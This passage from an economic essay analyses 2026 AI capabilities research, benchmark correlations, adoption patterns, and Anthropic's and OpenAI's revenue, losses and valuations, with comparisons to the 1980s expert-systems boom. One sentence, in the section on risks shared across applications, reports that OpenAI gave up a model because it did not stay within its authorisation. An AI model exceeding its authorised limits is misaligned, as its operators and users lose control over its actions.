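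Language models have spread widely and keep improving. It will take longer to find out how much they help other industries innovate. The definition also doesn't require profit, so a technology can meet it while the companies that sell it lose money.

AI researchers have claimed generality before. In 1957 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw began work on the General Problem Solver, which compared the current state of a problem with the goal and searched for actions that would reduce the difference. The method was general, but a person had to describe each problem's states and actions in a form the program could use. The program could solve puzzles such as getting missionaries and cannibals across a river, but real problems had too many possible steps and were much harder to describe. Cyc, Lenat's project to write down everyday knowledge, took the opposite approach and supplied facts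 instead of a general method. People had to extend both systems to new subjects by hand, whereas a language model gets much of its breadth from text that already covers those subjects.

### Benchmark scores rise together

A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 would mean no relation. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds.

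Researchers use principal component analysis to measure how much the scores have in common. The method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much as possible of the variation between models. This sum is the first component, or common factor. If there are K benchmarks and every pair has the same correlation r, the first component's share of the variation is:

share = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

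If five benchmarks are uncorrelated, the first principal component explains 20 per cent of the variance in their standardised scores. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, it explains 60 per cent, and at 0.875 it explains 90 per cent.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) tested this on models that had only been pretrained. The first principal component was roughly an average of all the benchmarks, and the next two mostly reflected reasoning and programming. Together, the three explained about 97 per cent of the variation in scores. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) repeated the test with newer models and cited a larger study by Ilić and Gignac. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used only benchmarks created since 2023.

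| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | nearly 80% |
| Ilić and Gignac, as cited by Krakauer | 591 | 12 | about 66% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Epoch AI | those with at least eight scores | since 2023 | about half |

The share of variation in AI models' test scores that a single factor explains depends heavily on which models and tests researchers choose, but even the lowest figure is high. In people, a single factor typically explains 40–60 per cent of the variation in mental test scores. The number of factors is less certain. The *ADELE technical blog* reports that one group found separate factors for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, while another found only a general one.

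A large common factor does not prove that models have a single underlying ability. Newer models beat older ones at almost everything, so a sample that covers several years will show high correlations between test scores even if developers improved each skill separately. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's time horizon measurements, which cover models from a 2019 version of GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5. Almost any test would rank those two models in the same order.

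Model size has a similar effect. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor in a large collection of test scores appeared to be a stand-in for model size. When he modelled size separately, that factor disappeared, and the remaining abilities predicted results on unfamiliar tests better than Ruan's method did. This is encouraging for anyone who pays for larger models, since size helps with many things at once, but it doesn't show whether work on one ability improves another.

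Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce nearly the same scores. In the "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, and developers work on many because customers want them all. The analysis also found a weak second component on which Anthropic's Claude models scored highest. These models were good at agentic tasks, in which a model carries out a series of actions, but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI's analyst took this as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding and its lead there did not extend to hard mathematics.

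Krakauer found weaker evidence of the same pattern. The first component's share of the variance in scores on four benchmarks fell from 92 per cent for models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64 per cent for those released after reasoning models arrived. But the later group contained only four models, and he says the data cannot confirm that the structure changed.

If funding fell in the deep world, a laboratory could work on one ability and its systems would still improve at everything. In the contingent world, it would have to choose which abilities to improve, and its products for other uses would fall behind.

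### How far training carries over

Reinforcement learning makes this question more pressing because it works best on tasks that a computer can check. *RLPR* (2025) describes a way to extend it to more tasks by rewarding a model according to the probability it gives to a known good answer, but someone still has to supply that answer.

Some skills carry over from one subject to another. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), training a small model on algorithmic exercises alone raised its scores in algebra by 29.1 per cent and in geometry by 22.3 per cent. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) used 92,000 exercises in six subjects. Models improved easily at mathematics, code and science after training on other subjects, probably because ordinary training text contains so much of all three. To get much better at logic, simulation and reading tables,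 they needed exercises in those subjects. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tested over 20 openly available reasoning models and found that progress in mathematics extended to other work in only some of them.

These studies of finished models are hard to interpret because developers train the models in different ways. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, ran a better-controlled experiment. They trained copies of one small model with the same RL algorithm and 5,000 prompts each, changing only the kind of prompt and the source of the reward. A program checked the final answers to mathematics prompts, while a reward model, a separate network trained on human preferences, scored the whole reply to conversational prompts.

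| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 26.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, checked by a program | 79.8 | 82.9 | 64.2 | 29.9 |
| Conversation, scored by a reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 79.4 | 61.2 |

Training on mathematics raised the model's coding score by 24 points, although the exercises included almost no programming. It also improved conversation, but much less than training on conversation did. A model that other researchers had trained on 46 times as many questions with checkable answers did no better at conversation. Training on conversation, by contrast, raised mathematics and coding scores almost as much as training on mathematics did.

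These results suggest that RL can work beyond subjects with checkable answers. But the model had only 4 billion parameters, and another AI model judged the conversations. A reply that people like can also be wrong, which matters more to a lawyer or a doctor than to someone who wants help with a speech. Training a reward model for a new profession also requires examples of what its members prefer, which cost money to collect.

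A system's ability can also be uneven within a subject. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes areas of competence next to areas of high error, and argues that users often can't tell which kind a task falls into. The best-known evidence is a 2023 experiment with 758 management consultants. As *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises it, access to a model greatly improved the consultants' work when a task lay within its abilities, but made their results worse on an equally hard task that lay outside them.

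In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh found a general factor across 156 models and ten benchmarks. They then gave ten models tests that psychologists use on people. One test involved finding tokens hidden in boxes without reopening boxes known to be empty. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when given only images, even though it could see its earlier moves, and 0.99 when the same information also appeared as text. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 on an easy image version, but its results varied widely over three identical runs.

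Newer models may handle these boxes correctly, and *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* advises repeating any failed test whenever a new model comes out. Still, a bank can't assume that a model that writes good summaries will also read its charts correctly, so it has to test each use. Testing costs much less than writing hundreds of rules, but the bank has to pay for it for every application.

### Why adoption goes one application at a time

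Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think costs like these will keep adoption slow. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* separates inventing AI methods from developing products, and both from the slower process of people adopting those products and organisations changing how they work. Methods can improve quickly while the later steps take decades.

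"AI as Normal Technology" describes the history of computing as a ladder of generality. Each step, from special-purpose machines to programmable computers and eventually to pretrained models, reduces the effort it takes to get a computer to do a new task, but never quite to zero. A hospital that wants a model to draft discharge letters still has to connect it to patient records, decide who checks the letters, and find out which mistakes the model makes. That work does little to help an insurer that wants to settle claims. Where mistakes are dangerous, organisations also have to introduce a system gradually, so they learn more slowly from experience.

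Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they had rearranged their factories around many small motors and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that exam results are a good measure of how well AI would do a job, since practicing law involves different work from answering bar-exam questions.

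Coding agents are the obvious counterexample, because they spread through software companies in months. But few other professions have all the advantages that programming had. The work was already on a computer, tests caught many of the errors, and programmers could often try a tool without waiting for their firm to reorganise. A stronger objection is that AI agents may do part of the integration work themselves by writing the software that connects a model to a firm's records. That would make each new use cheaper, but someone would still have to take responsibility for the results.

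If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a general model reaches its markets one by one, and its developer may depend on the first large market for years while the others develop. Their argument also implies some protection against disappointment spreading from one market to another, since a hospital that has rebuilt its procedures around a model is unlikely to abandon it because a marketing firm is disappointed.

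### What people use the models for

The largest study of consumer use is *How People Use ChatGPT*, which Aaron Chatterji and colleagues published in September 2025 with OpenAI's data. Software classified about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, and no researcher read the messages. The sample included free and paid consumer accounts but not business ones. Nearly 80 per cent of conversations were about practical guidance, finding information or writing, while only 4.2 per cent of messages were about programming. Over about a year, the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53 per cent to more than 70 per cent.

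Claude's users are different. For the January edition of its *Economic Index*, Anthropic (2026) had Claude classify anonymised transcripts from November 2025 by the kind of work involved. The sample contained a million conversations from the Claude app and website and a million records from the API, which lets other companies build Claude into their own software. Computing and mathematical tasks, mostly programming, made up about a third of the conversations and nearly half of the API records. The ten most common tasks, out of more than 3,000, accounted for 24 per cent of conversations.

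People clearly use language models for many things, and coding is a small part of what consumers do with ChatGPT. But both studies count conversations, which is a poor guide to revenue. A free user's question about dinner and an hour-long coding session may each count as one conversation, although only the coding session brings in much money. Both studies also rely on a company's data about its own customers. The OpenAI study left out ChatGPT's business users, who may well program more than consumers do.

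In an earlier edition, Anthropic argued that firms usually adopt an important technology for a narrow set of tasks first and for more general purposes later. If so, the prominence of coding could be a normal early stage. But a product with only one really good use would look the same at this point, so the trend in coding's share matters more than its current level. For its June edition, Anthropic (2026) began publishing monthly figures that separate the API from chat and from Cowork, its tool for general office work. These should make it easier to see whether other uses catch up.

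### How much of the revenue comes from coding

Anthropic's filings split revenue by how customers pay, not by what they use Claude for. In 2025, about $3.8 billion came from usage charges and $789 million from subscriptions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Programmers pay both ways, so these figures don't show how much revenue comes from coding.

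Sales of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, give a lower limit for coding's share of the company's revenue. PitchBook (2026), a research firm that covers private companies, puts Claude Code's annual recurring revenue at $2.5 billion and its share of corporate spending on AI coding at 54 per cent. AI Tool Briefing's blog post *Anthropic's $965B IPO* dates the $2.5 billion figure to February 2026, when Anthropic's total run rate was $14 billion, so Claude Code made up 18 per cent of the total. Coding's true share was higher, because other companies also pay to use Claude in their programming tools.

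The evidence for the upper end of the range is weak. AI Tool Briefing says that reports in the spring put Claude Code alone at 50–60 per cent of revenue, but it doesn't name the reports. The range matters because, if coding revenue halved and nothing else changed, Anthropic would lose 9 per cent of its revenue at the lowest figure and 30 per cent at the highest.

Anthropic's growth in 2026 is better evidence of dependence on coding. The analyst Henry Blodget calculated that its revenue rose 88 per cent in February, during the rush to adopt Claude Code, and 4 per cent in September. The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026) concludes that AI labs are still looking for a way into a much bigger market beyond coding. In the meantime, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026), Meta and Microsoft, which had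 spent billions of dollars on Anthropic's technology, were pushing their staff towards tools built in-house. Daily use of Codex, OpenAI's rival to Claude Code, had risen tenfold since early August, and companies of all kinds had begun to limit what their engineers spent on AI.

Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products is close to saturation, but does not claim to know. Anthropic mentions seasonal effects. Growth slowed, but revenue still rose by about 45 per cent in the third quarter. The slowdown came while Claude was improving, so a better model did not by itself bring in new uses quickly enough to replace the lost growth.

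Coding is a much broader application than the Russian translation that machine translation depended on in 1966. Firms in every industry write software, and no single agency can cancel the demand. OpenAI also seems less dependent on coding than Anthropic, judging by how consumers use its products. The claim that the gains do not rest on one application is therefore roughly right about use across the industry but unproven about income, and it was doubtful for Anthropic in early 2026.

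### What all the uses share

A company with many uses for its product is safer only if the uses do not all fail together. Suppose a developer earns equal amounts from n uses, each equally risky, and that every pair of uses has a correlation of ρ, so a higher ρ means that they tend to rise and fall together. The variance of the total, compared with that of a business of the same size with only one use, is:

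relative variance = (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

This formula also describes the common factor in benchmark scores. With 20 unrelated uses, the standard deviation of revenue is 78 per cent lower than with one use. With a correlation of 0.5, it is only 28 per cent lower, and adding more uses barely reduces it further. Revenues need not be correlated even if abilities are, since a bank and a school buy for different reasons. But when both buy the same model, its faults and its price affect both.

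The expert-systems industry was less exposed to a single failure. A change in tax law ruined Applied Expert Systems because its software planned clients' finances, but American Express could go on using its credit program. A comparable setback to a language model could affect everything its developer sells. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that Anthropic gets "substantially all" of its revenue from AI tools, and that models less than six months old brought in more than 80 per cent of it in one recent quarter. If the next model disappoints, sales to hospitals, law firms and programmers could all suffer. A security flaw can have the same effect. When OpenAI gave up GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not stay within its authorisation, every product that would have used it lost the upgrade.

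Falling prices are another risk that applications share. Yeni Şafak cites figures from the research firm Morningstar showing that the price of processing text has fallen 97 per cent since the end of 2024. Models that anyone can download trail the best closed ones by about four months, and their share of text traffic on the developer platform Vercel rose from 13 per cent in April 2026 to more than half in August. Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the spending on that platform, which indicates that many customers will pay more for a better model. If prices fall by 90 per cent, usage has to grow tenfold for spending to return to its earlier level. A Morningstar analyst thinks total spending would hold up even then, as long as usage keeps growing at its current pace.

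A price collapse would hurt developers and their investors but help most users, who could keep working with cheaper models. It could cause a financial bust without an AI winter. A general loss of trust would be worse for the technology itself. If a widely used model turned out to have leaked its customers' documents, for instance, unrelated firms might all stop using it in the same week. A law that restricted the data developers may train on, or made them liable for whatever their models do, could have an even wider effect because it would apply to every use and all the companies at once.

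Competition provides some protection, because a customer who loses confidence in one laboratory can often switch to another, and some firms already use several models for this reason. Switching does not help if the problem is with something all the laboratories need. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) cites a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that most of the world's capacity to make advanced chips is in Taiwan, and that efforts to build enough capacity elsewhere are still at an early stage.

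## What do measured usage and revenue show?

Customers paid Anthropic and OpenAI roughly $55 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so the present boom has plenty of buyers. Anthropic's revenue almost covered its operating costs, while OpenAI was still spending about twice its revenue. It is harder to establish how much the buyers gain, because the evidence is mostly surveys and counts of code, and most large customers have spent at that level for less than a year.

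### Anthropic's accounts

Until the autumn of 2026, outsiders knew the laboratories' finances mainly from leaks and from figures the companies chose to release. On 26 October, Anthropic filed a prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission to sell shares to the public. It added its third-quarter results on 2 November, and its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026) followed on 17 November. A company that misleads investors in these filings risks lawsuits and penalties, so the figures deserve more trust than ones passed to journalists. Auditors check the annual accounts, but the 2026 figures are unaudited (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

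| Period | Revenue | Operating result | Costs per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | | |
| 2024 | $386 million | | |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | Loss of over $8 billion | Over $2.70 |
| January–March 2026 | $4.73 billion | Loss of $1.67 billion | $1.35 |
| April–June 2026 | $11.56 billion | Profit of $974 million | $0.92 |
| July–September 2026 | $16.96 billion | Loss of $567 million | $1.03 |

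Anthropic's revenue grew much faster than the company had expected. In 2025, Anthropic projected revenue of about $15.2 billion for 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap*, and the company passed that figure by the end of June. Forecasters in the expert-systems boom, by contrast, predicted at least five times the sales that the industry achieved in 1990.

Growth then slowed from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million, roughly a tenth of what heavier use had added. In its amended filing, quoted in The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*, Anthropic says that customers have consistently wanted more computing than it could supply. If so, part of the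 slowdown reflects a shortage of machines rather than weak demand. But Anthropic is about to sell shares and has a good reason to prefer that explanation, which cannot account for customers who moved to a rival.

Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter had two main causes. It spent $5 billion on compute rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity booked years ahead, and it recorded $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Anthropic prefers an adjusted figure that also excludes share-based pay. By that measure it earned $2.5 billion, or 15 per cent of revenue, down from 19 per cent in the previous quarter. Share-based pay is a real cost, though, since employees would otherwise want more cash. The spending on short-notice compute may also continue, because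 Anthropic expects to use more of it in the near term.

Anthropic's computing costs fell from 201 per cent of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, then rose to about 58 per cent in the third quarter. The business also produced $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of 2026. In the same period, the company earned more than $1 billion in interest on money it had raised from investors, according to Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*. American accounting rules normally count interest received as operating cash, so perhaps a quarter of the $3.9 billion did not come from selling AI.

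### The $80.7 billion loss

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 IPO prospectus shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, calls it one of the largest half-year losses any company has recorded. Of that amount, $72.4 billion was an accounting charge on convertible notes (loans that investors can exchange for shares) and similar instruments.

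Suppose an investor lends a company $100 and may later exchange the loan for 1 per cent of its shares. When the company is worth $10,000, that stake is worth $100. If the company's value rises to $50,000, the stake is worth $500, and the company must record a $400 loss even though it has paid out nothing. Anthropic's charge grew with its valuation in the same way, from $1 billion in 2023 to $5.4 billion in 2024 and $34.3 billion in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

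The net loss for the year had reached $104 billion by the end of September. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* attributes $94.3 billion of it to such changes in value and another $10.4 billion to other expenses, mainly from financing agreements with partners. The operating loss was $1.26 billion, just over 1 per cent of the net loss.

The charge does reflect a cost, but existing shareholders bear it because they end up owning a smaller part of the company. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* suggests treating the notes as if investors had already exchanged them for shares. Net profit is a particularly bad guide to the health of a company with such notes. A fall in Anthropic's valuation before the exchange would have produced an accounting gain, so the company could have reported a large profit during a slump.

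### Customers and retention

Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 per cent at the end of September. For every $100 that customers were paying a year earlier, the same group, including those who had since left, was now paying about $900. Total revenue in the third quarter was 12.3 times as high as a year before. If the retention figure covers all customers and similar dates, about 73 per cent of that revenue came from customers who were already paying a year earlier, and most of the growth came from those customers buying more.

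This is good evidence that many customers find Claude useful, although retention is an average and can be high despite a lot of failures. If ten customers each paid $10, then nine left and the tenth now paid $900, the group's retention would still be 900 per cent. The rate also can't last. Anthropic's revenue over the 12 months to September was about $35 billion, and existing customers would have to pay over $300 billion in the following year to match it.

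The number of customers who pay at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to more than 11,900. According to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*, they include more than half of the Fortune 500. About 250 customers pay $10 million or more. No expert-systems company had a comparable range of buyers.

Five customers, whom Anthropic does not name, still provided about a quarter of its revenue from January to September, or about $8.3 billion, an average of $1.7 billion each. If all five halved their spending, Anthropic would lose about $2.1 billion per quarter at recent rates, a noticeable loss but one it could survive. By comparison, Applied Expert Systems lost most of its revenue when one client left. Muppidi and Hirsch add that many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and can cut their spending at any time.

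The company also depends on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose online marketplaces let businesses buy Claude through their existing cloud accounts. These marketplaces brought in 48 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023. Each business that buys this way is still a separate customer, but all three companies sell AI models that compete with Claude, and Anthropic warns that they could favour their own.

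Anthropic estimates that 5–7 per cent of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, these customers probably include other AI laboratories that train their models on Claude's answers. The sales came to $1.7–2.3 billion in nine months, about twice what the whole AI industry earned in 1990 (about $1 billion in today's money). But they may reflect demand for copying a model more than for using it.

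### OpenAI and the $70 billion that was $50 billion

OpenAI has not published full accounts, so the best figures for 2024 and 2025 come from audited documents that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, puts the 2025 net loss at about $38.5 billion, which includes a large accounting charge, as Anthropic's net loss does. Jacobs, in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, reports from the same documents that revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, while the operating loss grew from $8.78 billion to $20.92 billion.

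Research and development cost OpenAI $19.18 billion in 2025, more than its revenue. The direct cost of delivering its products was $7.5 billion, or 57 cents for each dollar of sales. If the $7.5 billion includes the cost of serving free ChatGPT users, OpenAI's sales more than covered the cost of delivering its products, and its losses came from developing new models and finding new customers.

In September 2026, Axios and other outlets reported that OpenAI's revenue run rate was near $70 billion. But in November, OpenAI told investors that its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, or $40 billion annualized. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* first reported this, and Bloomberg confirmed it through its own source in *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, carried by The Straits Times.

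*OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) resolved much of the conflict on 8 October by reporting OpenAI's own figure of $50 billion. AI shares fell on the news. Mills explains that the earlier $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue using Anthropic's method. When a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods comply with American accounting rules.

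Hindustan Times' *Why is OpenAI's annualized revenue $20 billion below earlier estimates?* gives a different explanation, that investors took an estimate of $40 billion for August and added 70 per cent growth, which makes $68 billion. Under either explanation, the $70 billion was not OpenAI's own measure of its sales.

The remaining gap between $50 billion and $40 billion is to be expected from a fast-growing company. Revenue of about $2.6 billion in July, $3.3 billion in August and $4.2 billion in September would total roughly $10 billion for the quarter. Multiplied by 12, September's revenue would be about $50 billion a year and August's just under $40 billion, close to the investors' estimate for that month. These monthly figures are a reconstruction, but they show that both reports can be right.

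Anthropic's numbers vary as much. At the end of September, its revenue over the previous 12 months was $35 billion, its latest quarter multiplied by four was $68 billion, and its run rate was $71 billion. A month later the run rate was $81 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. A run rate, the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12, shows recent changes but is misleading if that month was unusual, as December is for a toy shop. The risk is greater for AI companies because many customers pay for what they use and can use less the next month.

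The accounting difference also affects comparisons between the two companies. Anthropic's fees to partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, so they equaled at least a sixth of its revenue. If Anthropic deducted fees at that rate, its third-quarter revenue would be about $14 billion instead of $17 billion, and its lead over OpenAI would shrink from $7 billion to $4 billion.

OpenAI is much further from covering its costs. Its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion in the third quarter, or $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 in the second, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*. The loss rose by $800 million, but the ratio improved because revenue grew faster.

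Some of each company's growth probably came from taking business from the other. Business Today's *OpenAI’s revenue hits $10 billion, but its losses are still staggering* reports that OpenAI's revenue grew only 18 per cent in the second quarter, when Anthropic's more than doubled. OpenAI's revenue then grew by about 50 per cent in the third quarter. The two companies' combined revenue, a better measure of demand than either company's alone, grew by about 75 per cent in the second quarter and 47 per cent in the third, so growth slowed but remained very high.

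### How many people and firms use AI

ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, but only about 50 million of them, or between 5 and 6 per cent, pay. Free users may later start paying or see advertisements, but until then each question they ask adds to OpenAI's costs. Expert systems never had this many users, so the number is good evidence that language models are useful to ordinary people, but it is weak evidence that the business is sound.

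Survey estimates of how many firms use AI depend on the wording of the question. The US Census Bureau previously asked businesses whether they used AI to produce goods or services, and about 10 per cent said yes in the autumn of 2025. The bureau then began asking about use in any business function, including tasks such as drafting marketing emails with a chatbot, and the figure rose to around 18 per cent. That increase mostly reflects the new question, not a sudden rush to adopt AI. On the new question alone, the share rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to an August 2026 article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis.

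That is steady growth, but far slower than the growth in revenue. The two are compatible because the survey counts every firm equally, whatever its size, and most firms are small. A few thousand large companies can multiply their spending without changing the Census figure. Adoption also has plenty of room to grow, since nearly four in five American firms still reported no use of AI.

### Whether use pays off

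In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 37 per cent of companies said AI had affected their earnings before interest and tax. That was much the same as the year before, even though the share of companies with revenue above $1 billion that were expanding their use of AI agents had risen from 27 to 40 per cent.

AI could be helping firms without raising their profits, because large firms take time to reorganise and competition can pass the benefit on to customers as lower prices. But executives' impressions are also unreliable. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved a great deal since, so the result is better evidence that self-reports can be wrong than of how AI affects programmers' speed today.

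Software studies can compare effort with results more directly. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases of finished software by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match. MIT's Sloan School of Management summarised their work in September 2026.

The first two numbers are consistent if writing code is only part of the job. Suppose writing code takes 36 per cent of the time needed for a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast. The other 64 per cent, which includes deciding what to build, testing and review, takes as long as before. Total time falls to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or 77 per cent, so the same team can release 30 per cent more. Even if AI wrote code instantly, the team could release only 56 per cent more unless the rest of the work also got faster.

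The lack of extra downloads is more worrying, because it suggests that people wanted the additional software less. But download counts exclude programs that firms build for their own use, which account for much of commercial coding. Anthropic says its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Its revenue per employee rose less than fivefold in the last year, from $1.4 million to $6.6 million, and much of that increase came from demand for Claude. So lines of code are a poor measure of value, even at a company that has done very well from AI.

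The most quoted evidence of failure is the claim that 95 per cent of companies' AI pilots fail. It comes from a 2025 report by MIT's NANDA project, which reviewed over 300 publicly announced AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences. The report found that 60 per cent of organisations had considered a tool built for a particular task, 20 per cent had piloted one, and 5 per cent had put one into use with a marked and lasting effect.

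The 95 per cent therefore includes organisations that never ran a pilot. Among those that did, the failure rate was 75 per cent. General chatbots did much better, with about 40 per cent of organisations putting them into use. The sample was small and not random, the researchers relied on people's own judgement of success, and the work predates the coding agents that drove sales in 2026. NANDA also develops technology for AI agents, so it had some interest in finding fault with existing products. The headline figure is not a failure rate for AI, but the study is reasonable evidence that custom projects often disappointed early buyers.

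Customers' spending is stronger evidence than any of these surveys, because a firm that increases its spending ninefold presumably expects something in return. That expectation may still be wrong, and Jacobs reports that some business customers have begun to resist paying by the token and to demand clearer returns.

### The scale of the 1980s boom and this one

Comparisons with the expert-systems boom usually ignore inflation and economic growth. American consumer prices nearly tripled between 1985 and 2024, and the economy grew almost sevenfold before adjusting for inflation. The table adjusts one comparison of investment and one of sales for both changes. The investment figures are the ones Senator used, the 1990 sales figure is Phillips's, and the 2026 sales figure covers only Anthropic and OpenAI from January to September.

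| What is compared | Then | Now | Ratio in money | Ratio after inflation | Ratio as a share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment, 1985 and 2024 | $1 billion | $252 billion | 252 | about 86 | about 37 |
| Sales, 1990 and nine months of 2026 | $0.4 billion | about $55 billion | about 140 | about 55 | about 35 |

These ratios are rough. Both booms had customers outside the United States, and the 1990 figure dates from after the expert-systems industry had got into trouble. The 2026 figure leaves out Google, Microsoft and every Chinese developer, so it understates present sales. Even so, AI's share of the economy is now dozens of times larger than it was in the 1980s, and Anthropic alone takes in as much revenue in six days as the whole industry did in all of 1990, adjusted for inflation.

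### What revenue cannot rule out

Sales on this scale rule out a boom without demand, like the machine translation boom of the 1960s. They do not show how many people would buy at a price that covered all the costs. If usage had stayed the same, OpenAI would have had to charge about 2.1 times as much in the third quarter to break even on its adjusted measure, but some customers would have left at that price. Anthropic would have had to charge only 3 per cent more.

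A developer could also break even by doing less research, but it might soon lose customers. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from models less than six months old, so research is closer to a running cost than to an optional investment. Prices that cover only the cost of answering questions are therefore subsidised, unless competition eases enough for developers to release new models less often.

It is also too early to tell how much of the spending comes from trial budgets. A year earlier, only about 950 customers were paying Anthropic $100,000 or more, so at least 92 per cent of its present large customers have reached that level since then. These newer large customers have not yet had to justify the cost through several annual budgets or a recession. But large customers seem to be using Claude for more things. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that more than half of them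 used both the developer platform and at least one of Anthropic's own applications in the third quarter, up from about 30 per cent at the end of 2025.

Finally, AI companies sell to each other. Anthropic describes the big cloud companies as investors, customers, distributors and competitors all at once, and Reuters calls Anthropic's financial relationship with Amazon and Google increasingly circular. If a start-up pays for Claude with investors' money, the revenue is real but will last only as long as investors keep funding the start-up. Even if Anthropic's five largest customers were all AI or cloud companies, three-quarters of its revenue would still come from other customers. However, some of those smaller customers are also AI start-ups that pay with venture capital.

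## Can revenue pay for the spending, and what did the sell-off of November 2026 show?

AI companies do not yet earn enough to pay for the data centres the technology industry is building. The spending will pay off only if sales keep growing quickly for several more years. Investors became less sure of that in the autumn of 2026, and AI shares fell steeply before recovering part of their losses by early December.

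### How investors can lose money while sales triple

Anthropic's market value reached roughly $1.6 trillion on 3 December, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. That is about 24 times its annualised third-quarter revenue of $68 billion. Suppose an investor buys at this price and wants to earn 10 per cent a year. The company then has to be worth $2.6 trillion after five years. If the market values it at 25 times its annual profit, it has to earn $103 billion. If it keeps a quarter of its revenue as profit, that takes revenue of about $410 billion, six times the current level. If revenue only triples, the company is worth $1.3 trillion on the same assumptions, and the investor has lost a fifth of the money.

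A multiple of 25 is fairly generous. The large American companies in the S&P 500 traded at about 17 times expected earnings at the start of December, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026). But a company that keeps more than a quarter of its revenue as profit would need fewer sales.

The owners of data centres have a further problem, because chips lose value whether or not anyone uses them.

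### What the largest companies plan to spend

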